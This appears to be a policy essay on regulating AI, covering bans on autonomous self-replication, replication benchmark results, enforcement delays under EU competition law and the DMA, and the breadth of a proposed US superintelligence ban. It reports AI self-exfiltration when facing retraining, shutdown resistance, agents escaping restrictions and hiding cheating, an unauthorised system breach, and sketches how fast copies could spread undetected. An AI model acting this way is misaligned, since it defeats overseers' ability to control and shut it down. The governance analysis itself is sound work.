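> The operator of an AI system commits a violation if the system makes a working copy of itself, exact or altered, and the copy causes death, serious injury or more than $1 million of damage that the operator could have prevented with reasonable care.

In both clauses, "operator" means whoever runs the system, and "working copy" means a copy that can carry out tasks. The table shows how the clauses apply to five cases.

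| Case | Flat ban | Harm-based version |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service adds copies of a model when demand rises | Lawful, because the operator's ordinary software makes the copies | Lawful, for the same reason |
| An agent starts sub-agents that its operator has authorised | Lawful up to the approved number, if the operator also owns the computers or their owner has agreed | Violation if a sub-agent causes serious harm that reasonable care would have prevented |
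| Backup software copies a model's weights every night | Lawful, because the system does not make the copy and a stored file is not a working copy | Lawful, for the same reasons |
| A user downloads an open-weight model | Lawful, because a person makes the copy | Lawful, for the same reason |
| A system copies itself to an outside server without permission | Violation as soon as the copy works | Lawful unless the copy causes serious harm that reasonable care would have prevented |

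The flat ban leaves most ordinary computing alone only because of a few words in its text. If it required explicit human approval for each copy of an AI system, a cloud service could break the law whenever it added copies to meet demand, and backup software could break it with each nightly backup.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends drafting a red line by identifying what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them. It suggests that self-replication is easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes. In the table, the nightly backup is clearly acceptable, while the unauthorised copy on an outside server is clearly unacceptable.

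Sub-agents fall in the grey area. A sub-agent is often the same model with narrower instructions, and if the model's supplier hosts it, no weights move. Lawyers could argue over whether it is an "altered" copy. The cloud service would also become a harder case if an AI agent managed the servers and decided when to add copies. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested 21 models in this role, asking them to keep a service running under threat of termination. Some kept adding copies inside a deployment that was about to close, which did not help. Gemini-2.5-flash-preview had an "overuse rate" of 80% and made the move that would have saved the service only 20% of the time. An operator who had approved ten copies might find that the agent had made 30, which would violate the flat ban even though every copy ran on the operator's own machines.

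The harm-based version applies whether or not the replication was approved. If an authorised sub-agent erased a hospital's records through its operator's carelessness, the operator would violate the harm-based version but not the flat ban. A legislature could extend the harm-based version to unauthorised copies that have not yet hurt anyone by adding "or creates a substantial risk of such harm", but the enforcer would then have to prove that an idle copy on a distant server posed a substantial risk.

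### What the tests measure

Early tests found that AI models had little ability to replicate themselves. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4o had succeeded in none of 100 trials on replication tasks, though it completed some of the steps. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides replication into obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing a copy on new computers and keeping it running there. *RepliBench* tested five models and found no credible threat yet, but noted rapid improvement.

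In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a steep rise in success rates on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI also warned that its tasks were simplified versions of real actions.

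Air, Volkov and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They told each model to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Successes in all runs | Successes when the model did not refuse |
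|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 40 (72%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 50 | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 82 (15%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open weights) | 9 of 124 (7%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open weights) | 16 of 59 (27%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Their scores still measure skill at the task, but a ban on a system copying "itself" would not literally cover what they did. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and in one demonstration Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, ending on a third continent. A human gave it one instruction at the start and did not intervene after that.

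The servers were much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, the instructions named the target, and the machines had the expensive processors that large models need. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models could not reliably complete key steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. An agent that breaks into a server does not have to pass those checks, so the two findings are compatible.

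In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens. According to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete the individual steps but struggled with the full sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the full sequence in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic forecast that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

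These tests measure what a model can do when told to, which differs from what it will do unprompted. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI said in December 2025 that there was "not yet evidence" of spontaneous attempts. However, models have tried in contrived situations. Air and colleagues recount that one research team trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then exfiltrated its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

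Recent system cards, the safety reports developers publish with new models, state their conclusions in broad terms. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A regulator could not derive a replication rate from either statement. Both companies once treated autonomous replication as a capability that called for stronger safeguards. Air and colleagues report that OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it and that Anthropic has removed it from the thresholds that trigger those safeguards. An enforcer would therefore probably need its own tests for replication.

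These results are a problem for a capability ban. If the law set the limit at a 20% success rate, excluding refusals, it would ban Qwen3.6-27B, which people can already download and run on a processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Counting refusals as failures would not help much, because Air and colleagues could avoid many of them by describing the task differently, and users can remove safety training from open weights. A legislature could exempt existing models, but it would then ban new models for an ability that older ones already have.

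Another problem with a capability ban is that it is hard to prove a general-purpose model safe. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* acknowledges that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance, but would still require them to. A conduct ban avoids this problem because an operator would only need to prevent unauthorised copies, not prove that its model could never make one.

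### Finding an unauthorised copy

Air and colleagues think detection is possible in principle, because copying a large model transfers a lot of data and makes unusual demands on processors. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. But AI companies routinely move files of that size and start new servers, and the agents in the experiments used different methods to transfer and set up the copies.

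Speed is another difficulty. A replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the security company Mandiant put the median time for organisations to detect an intrusion at 10 days. Suppose each attempt takes an hour and succeeds 6% of the time, the rate Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached in the third link of a laboratory chain. A copy that survived for ten days could make 240 attempts, producing about 14 new copies, each of which could do the same. This assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, but Air and colleagues think finding suitable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory.

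Sceptics doubt that large models could spread unnoticed. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins, one of the experts it quotes, said that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate because it needs so many resources. This is a good reason to expect smaller systems to spread first. A model that fits on a household device would be harder to notice, and an agent made of a few text files would be harder still, although the company supplying its language model could cut off access. A conduct ban would therefore be easier to enforce against the largest models, whose operators keep records and whose copies are conspicuous, than against small models that anyone can run.

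### Does the danger lie in the copying?

The case for a ban starts with how hard it is to stop a system that has spread. An operator can shut down one system on its own servers, but to stop a replicating system, someone must find and disable every copy. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's October warning that a "replicator like this would be challenging to shut down". According to BGR, researchers at Fudan University called successful self-replication "an early signal for rogue AIs" and an essential step towards outsmarting humans. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* reproduces an earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which recommended shutting down any system that crossed a red line, "including all copies". A flat ban gives up little and lets the enforcer act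 while there is only one copy, when shutdown is much easier.

According to the World Economic Forum's article, a good red line forbids behaviour that is clearly defined, obviously unacceptable, and unacceptable everywhere. Replication fits the first criterion well if the drafter defines a copy carefully. It fits the second less well, because the article says a violation should amount to severe harm, and an unauthorised copy that sits idle has harmed nobody. Whether such a copy is unacceptable depends on what might follow. The third criterion requires countries to agree on whose approval counts, since a server's owner may live in one country and the operator in another.

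Opponents of a ban can argue that copying is ordinary computing and that the danger comes from what a system does. *How to Count AIs* questions whether a model that exfiltrates its weights has escaped. If an agent's goals concern only itself, a copy is a separate agent whose success does not matter to the original. An experiment by Palisade offers some evidence against this view. Models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer hosted "the only copy of you", so they may treat a surviving copy as a form of survival. But a copy can be dangerous whether or not the original cares about it.

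Watkins considers criminals a more immediate worry than rogue systems. Criminals already break the law when they enter other people's computers, so a replication ban would add little protection against them. It would add more where no person intended the break-in, because hacking laws may then apply to nobody. The flat ban would make the operator responsible without any proof of intent.

The incidents of 2026, in which developers' models entered outside computer systems, are opponents' best evidence. Anthropic found that each of its own incidents involved a single instance of Claude, which did not coordinate with other agents or try to conceal its actions. Those incidents were serious but involved no replication, so neither of the model clauses would have applied. To cover them, a legislature would have to ban AI systems from breaking into computer systems, another item on the World Economic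 Forum's list, whether or not they leave a copy of themselves behind.

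## How quickly each kind of rule can act

A ban on autonomous replication lets an enforcer act on the first unauthorised copy, but that helps little if the case then takes years. Each stage adds delay. Legislators have to write the law and bring it into force. An enforcer then has to discover and prove a violation, the defendant may appeal, and the company has to change its conduct.

A ban mainly saves time at the proof stage, which can take years even when the harm is well known, as it did with asbestos. Companies that obey a ban also change their behaviour without anyone having to sue them. A harm-based standard tends to save time at the start, because legislators don't have to agree on a list of dangerous acts and a suitable law may already exist. Neither kind of rule speeds up detection if only the company knows what happened.

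### The same complaint against Google under two laws

The European Union has pursued Google for favouring its own shopping service under both kinds of rule. EU antitrust law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and the European Commission generally has to show that the conduct could harm competition. The Commission opened its investigation on 30 November 2010, after rival search services complained (European Commission, *Antitrust*, 2010). According to the law firm Shearman & Sterling, Google offered commitments three times to try to settle. The Commission brought formal charges in April 2015 and fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation opened.

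Much of the argument was about the effects of Google's conduct. According to the law firm Hammarskiöld's *On September 10 2024 we have reached the end* (2024), Google's appeal disputed the causal link between its conduct and the probable effects, and said the Commission should have examined whether the conduct could drive out equally efficient rivals. Google lost on both points, but the lower court had already annulled one of the Commission's findings. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024) explains that the Commission had not proved even potential effects on the market for general search.

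The Digital Markets Act of 2022 instead lists what "gatekeepers", the largest digital platforms, must and must not do. For example, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar services from other companies. The obligations applied from March 2024, and the Commission opened investigations into Apple, Google and Meta that month. Thirteen months later, in April 2025, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA* (Munch, 2025) explains that Apple had stopped app developers from steering customers to offers outside its store, and that Meta had not let people choose a service that used less of their personal data.

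Google's case took longer than the earlier one. The European Commission's fines against Google included €460 million for favouring its own services, such as shopping, in search results (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The table compares the two cases.

| Stage | Antitrust case | Digital Markets Act case |
|---|---|---|
| From proposing the law to applying it | None, since the prohibition dates from 1957 | 39 months |
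| From opening the case to formal charges or preliminary findings | 53 months | 12 months |
| From there to a decision | 26 months | 16 months |
| Time allowed to comply | 90 days | 60 days |
| Appeals | 86 months | Google was considering one in July 2026 |

The Commission reached its decision in 28 months, compared with 79 in the antitrust case. But most of the time saved came before the formal charges, and in the antitrust case the Commission had spent much of that stage on failed settlement talks. Not having to prove effects may therefore explain less of the difference than the totals suggest.

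The 86 months of appeals also exaggerate the delay, because Google had to comply in the meantime. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) gave the company 90 days to stop or face further penalties. Google told Euronews (2024) that it had changed its service in 2017 and that the change had worked for more than seven years. But in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, a Stockholm court found that the abuse had never stopped and awarded damages to the Swedish company Klarna.

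Later antitrust cases may go faster, because courts have since clarified what the Commission has to prove. In *Google Android* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed that the Commission does not always have to work out what would have happened without the conduct, or show that the conduct could shut out equally efficient rivals. But this clarification came 11 years after the Commission opened the case in April 2015.

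Under the Digital Markets Act, the dispute shifted from effects to definitions. Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival services or users, and the Commission replied that it did not need any. PPC Land describes a 153-page decision about what counts as a search engine, when another company's service is "similar", and whether features such as a solitaire game on the results page are separate services. Under the Act, the Commission should aim to decide within 12 months. By March 2026, a coalition of 18 groups was complaining that the Commission was about a year past that target.

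### What legislators learned from the slower cases

The 28 months do not include the time it took to make the law. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, five years and seven months before the finding against Google's shopping results. The antitrust investigation took only a year longer. But legislators had to write the Act only once, and by April 2026 it covered 23 services run by seven companies.

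Legislators also knew what to put in the Act because of earlier investigations. ICLE, a think tank that opposes some of the bans, says antitrust cases clearly inspired many of the Act's prohibitions, but objects that some of those cases never reached a ruling. For instance, the Act forbids gatekeepers to use their business customers' private data to compete with them, but the Commission settled its case against Amazon over that practice without deciding whether it was unlawful. Legislators writing a ban on autonomous replication would have no earlier cases from which to learn where companies would contest the wording.

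The Act also did not settle what compliance requires. The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) counts seven non-compliance investigations in the first two years. Two had ended in fines, one had ended without a fine after Apple made changes, and four were still open. The Commission says that case-by-case antitrust enforcement would have taken significantly longer, if it had worked at all, but admits that enforcement problems slowed progress.

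The Commission was judging its own work, and others were more critical. Technology companies accused it of ignoring harm to consumers and businesses, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC's 'unbalanced' evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026). The digital rights group EDRi blamed lax enforcement and political interference in *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026). When the Commission fined Google in July 2026, rail, airline and hospitality groups welcomed the decision but said in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that nobody had yet resolved how compliance would work in practice.

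A listed obligation can apply for years before anyone settles the details. Google's duty to share search data with rivals has applied since March 2024. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission began in January 2026 to work out exactly what Google had to share, and finished that July.

### The AI Act's timetable

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its bans took effect six months later, in February 2025. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. That gives companies 40 or 48 months to prepare for these duties, compared with six for the bans.

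The gap reflects how much detail each kind of rule needs, not how long harm takes to prove, since the high-risk duties don't require proof of harm either. A company can obey a ban by stopping the banned conduct, but to manage risk properly it needs to know which tests to run, what records to keep and how good its data must be. Even the bans began to apply two days before the Commission published its guidance on them, and the penalties took effect only in August 2025.

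Legislators can sometimes agree on a new ban quickly. The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply within a year of the scandal over Grok. The ban was narrow, the victims were easy to identify, and the Digital Omnibus was already going through the legislature. Without a bill already in progress, updating the bans is slow. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list itself, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to approve any change to the bans.

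AI can change a great deal during even a fairly quick case. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 41.3%. The two results are 13 months apart, which is as long as the Commission took to investigate and fine Apple and Meta. An enforcer that must prove a particular model dangerous may well win its case only after the developer has replaced the model. A ban on an act such as unauthorised copying would still apply to the replacement, though a ban based on a capability threshold might need revising by then.

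### American cases under older laws

American officials have acted against AI companies without waiting for a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed both, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It is using a power it has had since 1938, which covers unfair or deceptive practices.

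The FTC avoided decades of legislative work, but it will have more to prove. To show that a practice is unfair, it needs evidence that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that the benefits do not outweigh it. But an investigation can influence a company before the FTC proves any of this. Axios reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

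Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it had encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". The states may find it easier to prove that OpenAI misled the public than that a chatbot caused a particular death. The suits came more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and trials and appeals have yet to take place.

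Months can pass before an enforcer learns there is something to investigate. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Nobody told the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

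If Australia had banned AI systems from entering government computers without permission, the breach would have violated the ban in June, but the enforcer could not have started work until September. A law triggered only by serious harm might never have applied. To shorten the delay, Australia would also have needed a reporting deadline, like California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours. Such deadlines usually run from when a company discovers an incident, so they do little to speed up enforcement if the company isn't looking for incidents.

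### Orders before a final decision

An enforcer under a harm-based standard can sometimes act before finishing its case. Under EU antitrust law, the Commission can order interim measures if it has preliminary evidence of a violation and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In October 2019 it told the chipmaker Broadcom to suspend certain contract terms, less than four months after opening its investigation. It had not used this power in the previous 18 years, which suggests that the test is hard to meet or that officials are reluctant to use it.

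In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into a Meta policy that kept rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp, and by April 2026 it had sent Meta a new set of charges proposing interim measures. Its review of the Digital Markets Act cites the case as an example of using competition law against new practices. The Commission had proposed the Act's list of obligations two years before ChatGPT appeared. In this case competition law, which is older and vaguer than the Act, could respond sooner than legislators could have extended the list.

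American courts can issue preliminary injunctions, but the party asking for one must usually show that it is likely to win and that it will suffer irreparable harm otherwise. It therefore still needs evidence of harm, with less time to collect it. Under a ban on unauthorised copying, a regulator could show the judge server records of the copy, which would make a quick order easier to obtain. Anthropic's draft bill would require proof that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, which is harder to establish in a few days.

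Mowshowitz wants a power to stop an activity first and argue about it afterwards, which would be quicker still. A legislature could attach that power to either kind of rule, as long as a hearing followed within days.

Companies can ask for interim relief too. In September 2026 Google challenged the order to share its search data and asked an EU court to suspend it in the meantime, citing privacy risks, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). Google's warning, reported in the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), is the kind of argument regulators use when they want to act early. If a court grants such a request, a rule already in force can have no practical effect for years.

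### Bans that outlive their reason

A harm-based standard no longer penalises conduct once it stops being harmful. A ban stays in force until somebody repeals it, and the people it inconveniences may be too few or too poorly organised to get it repealed.

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks this kind of mistake is likely in AI. In *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026), he objects that competition regulators are considering action against partnerships between AI developers and large technology companies before they can identify any significant harm. He argues that these partnerships mostly give developers the money and computing power they need, and points out that dominance in technology can end abruptly. Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones in the 2000s until the iPhone and Android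 displaced them, so a ban written to restrain them would soon have served little purpose.

This argument, like Easterbrook's for restraint, is more convincing when applied to market power, which a better product can remove, than to an AI system that has spread beyond its developer's control.

Regular reviews can remove some outdated rules. The Digital Markets Act requires the Commission to review it every three years. The Commission can also release a service from the Act's obligations if it no longer meets the criteria, as it did with Facebook Marketplace in April 2025. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them.

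A sunset clause goes further by ending a ban on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Legislators may fail to renew a rule they still want. America's security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because the Senate did not act in time, although the House had voted almost unanimously to extend them. A legislature could reduce that risk for AI by letting a regulator extend a ban once, for a limited period, if the regulator published its evidence that the danger remained.

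## How bans catch harmless work, and ways to narrow them

Expiry dates help when a ban becomes too broad over time, but a ban can also be too broad from the start. Overbreadth, the extent to which a rule forbids harmless or useful conduct, has three main sources.

One reason bans catch harmless work is that they often rely on a proxy. Legislators often can't ban the danger itself, so they ban something that tends to accompany it and is easier to check. American states set the drinking age at 21 because a bartender can check a customer's age but not their maturity, so the law also stops many sensible 20-year-olds from buying alcohol. In AI law, the proxy may be the computing power used in training, or an ability such as finding flaws in software, which defenders need as much as attackers do.

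Undefined terms have a similar effect. If a law bans "advanced" systems without defining the term, an enforcer can pick the widest meaning, and a cautious company has to plan for that.

Fear of the penalty can stop work that the ban doesn't cover. A company that risks a $10,000 fine may work right up to the legal limit, but an engineer who risks prison will stay well inside it, especially if the limit is unclear.

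### A ban on superintelligence and its precursors

All three problems arise in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

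*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The other covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so.

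The word "match" greatly broadens the summary's wording, which covers artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence, which would only equal human reasoning. The wording also leaves open whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert, and how many tasks make a broad range.

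The bill goes further by banning systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six such characteristics, and having any one of them makes a system illegal. The first, quoted by Del Schlangen in Reason in November 2026, is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. According to Roll Call, the list also includes the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

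The law would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying such a system, even for use inside their own company. It would therefore apply to an investor who had never seen the model and to a student who had downloaded it. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

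### Four systems the ban might cover

Schlangen mainly objects that the ban would cover AI already in use. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill lists both abilities. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research and development. Lawyers could argue over whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that the bill puts no such qualifier on "automate".

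The list may also cover systems that few people consider dangerous.

| System | Listed trait | Would the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading developer's coding agent | Automates AI research; hacks into computers | Yes, on the sponsors' own description |
| A program that tries out designs for neural networks and keeps the best, of a kind Google was using by 2017 | Automates one step of AI research | Yes, if automating one step is enough |
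| Cicero, a program that Meta built in 2022 to play the negotiation game Diplomacy | Deceives humans, since researchers later found that it had broken promises to other players | Yes, if lying in a game counts |
| A model that safety researchers have trained to deceive people so that they can study deception | Deceives humans | Yes, and the researchers cannot remove the trait without ending the study |

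Meta could argue that a trait is illegal only if it "could lead to" superintelligence, and that Cicero's bluffing could not. If a court agreed, the ban would be much narrower, but prosecutors would have to prove in each case that the trait could lead to superintelligence, and nobody knows how to do that. The list is easy to enforce only if a court applies it literally, and then it covers Cicero.

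A developer might be able to keep a model by removing the banned trait, because the new department would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities". This might work for knowledge of biological weapons, which a developer can try to leave out of the training data. It would work badly for the ability to do AI research, which depends on the same programming skills that other users need.

Much of the bill's breadth comes from requiring only one trait. As an invented example, suppose each of the six traits appears in 10% of harmless advanced systems and 70% of dangerous ones, and that having one trait doesn't make another more likely.

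| Traits needed for a violation | Dangerous systems banned | Harmless systems banned |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.9% | 47% |
| Two | 98.9% | 11% |
| Three | 93.0% | 1.6% |

Requiring two traits instead of one would let through about one more dangerous system in every 100 and spare about 35 harmless ones. The real gain would probably be smaller, because more capable models tend to have several of these traits. Some traits are alarming enough by themselves, so a legislature could ban any system that gives serious help with biological weapons, and ban other systems only if they have at least two of the remaining traits.

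### What the sponsors say in reply

The bill's sponsors see stopping some existing systems as its purpose. Casar said Congress should "immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control", according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The same announcement reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a task they had been set, and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

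The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. On this view, if today's models would violate the ban, Congress should have passed it sooner. Some people whose work the ban would stop agree. Cappelletti quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, who said a ban on developing superintelligence "would be a positive change for the foreseeable future".

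This is a good answer for frontier agents, because anyone who thinks they are too dangerous to run will not consider a ban on them too broad. But it does not justify banning Cicero or a program that designs small neural networks. It is also hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, and with his hopes for medical breakthroughs, because a general model that can speed up medical research can probably speed up AI research too.

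In a separate reply to the complaint about vague definitions, Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation. He adds that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Drug laws rely on chemists in this way, but governments normally publish a list of illegal drugs before they prosecute anyone for possessing them. The bill's expert advisory board could help the new department publish a similar list for AI, so developers would know which systems were illegal before they risked prison.

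Schlangen's second objection is that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. This makes the ban's breadth a more urgent problem, because a developer who has read the sponsors' statements about today's models would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk.

The threat of prison also affects employees differently from their employers. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of being illegal and would earn the company $50 million and its lead engineer a $100,000 bonus. A company that faced only a $1 billion fine might go ahead, because its expected penalty would be $10 million. Few engineers would accept a 1% chance of 20 years in prison for $100,000, so the project would probably stop even though it was 99% likely to be lawful. Other bills rely on fines instead. Senator Josh Hawley's 2025 bill would fine developers at least $1 million a day for failing to comply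 with federal testing, according to the bill tracker Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

Even some groups that share the sponsors' fears want a narrower law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

### Banning self-improvement alone

In November 2026, Casar said that a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. Banning only recursive self-improvement would spare Cicero and most research on deception.

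Such a bill would need a definition, though. Schlangen notes that the existing bill uses "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not explain it. An AI system might suggest code that a researcher checks, run a researcher's experiments overnight, or choose the experiments and train its own successor. Most people would call the first ordinary programming and the last recursive self-improvement. Running experiments overnight falls in between, and it is hardly a fringe activity. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls using AI to speed up AI research an "especially consequential" field. A legislature could draw the line at a specific decision, for example by requiring a named person to approve every large training run. An inspector could check for that approval without judging how much the AI system had contributed.

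Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, planned a bill that would ban models for what they do. According to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, the Human Control Over AI Act would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. On that description, a model that could rewrite its shutdown controls but never did would be lawful, whereas the Sanders and Casar bill would ban it for being able to modify its own functions.

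Khanna's criminal penalties are also narrower. They would apply to employees who disable safeguards and people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Because prosecutors would have to prove knowledge in deployment cases, an honest researcher would have less to fear than under a law that punishes recklessness.

A British bill, like American proposals, seeks to ban superintelligent AI (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). If two countries adopted different definitions, a model that a company had lawfully trained in one could be a crime to possess in the other.

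### Exceptions, research permits and presumptions

The simplest way to narrow a ban is to list exceptions, such as one for programs that play games. Somebody then has to prove that an exception applies. Under American federal drug law, prosecutors do not have to rule out every exemption in advance, but a defendant who relies on one must produce some evidence that it applies. *Ruan v. United States* (2022) concerned two doctors convicted of prescribing opioids unlawfully. The Supreme Court held that once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to prescribe, the prosecutor must prove that the doctor knew or intended that the prescriptions were unauthorised. An AI law could likewise require Meta to produce evidence that Cicero was a game-playing program, and then require the prosecutor to prove otherwise.

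Exceptions to a ban cause little delay, because nobody has to wait for permission. But legislators have to anticipate the harmless uses, and lawyers can dispute the wording of every exception, as has already happened with the safety exception in Europe's ban on emotion recognition.

A research permit suits work that is useful because it involves the banned conduct, such as training a deceptive model to study it. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar exception, letting countries make small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, for research, medicine and protection against attack. No country may hold more than a tonne of them in total, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine does not have to be declared to international inspectors. An AI law could likewise let researchers train small deceptive models freely and require a permit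 for larger ones. The size limit would need regular revision, because small models keep gaining abilities that once required large ones.

A permit system requires researchers to justify their work before it starts. The main drawback is delay, which can be severe if the agency has no reason to hurry. For about half a century, the University of Mississippi was the only institution with US government permission to grow cannabis for research. The Drug Enforcement Administration invited other growers to apply in 2016 but did not approve any until 2021. A legislature could make approval automatic if the agency does not respond by a deadline, though it might not want to take that risk with the largest models.

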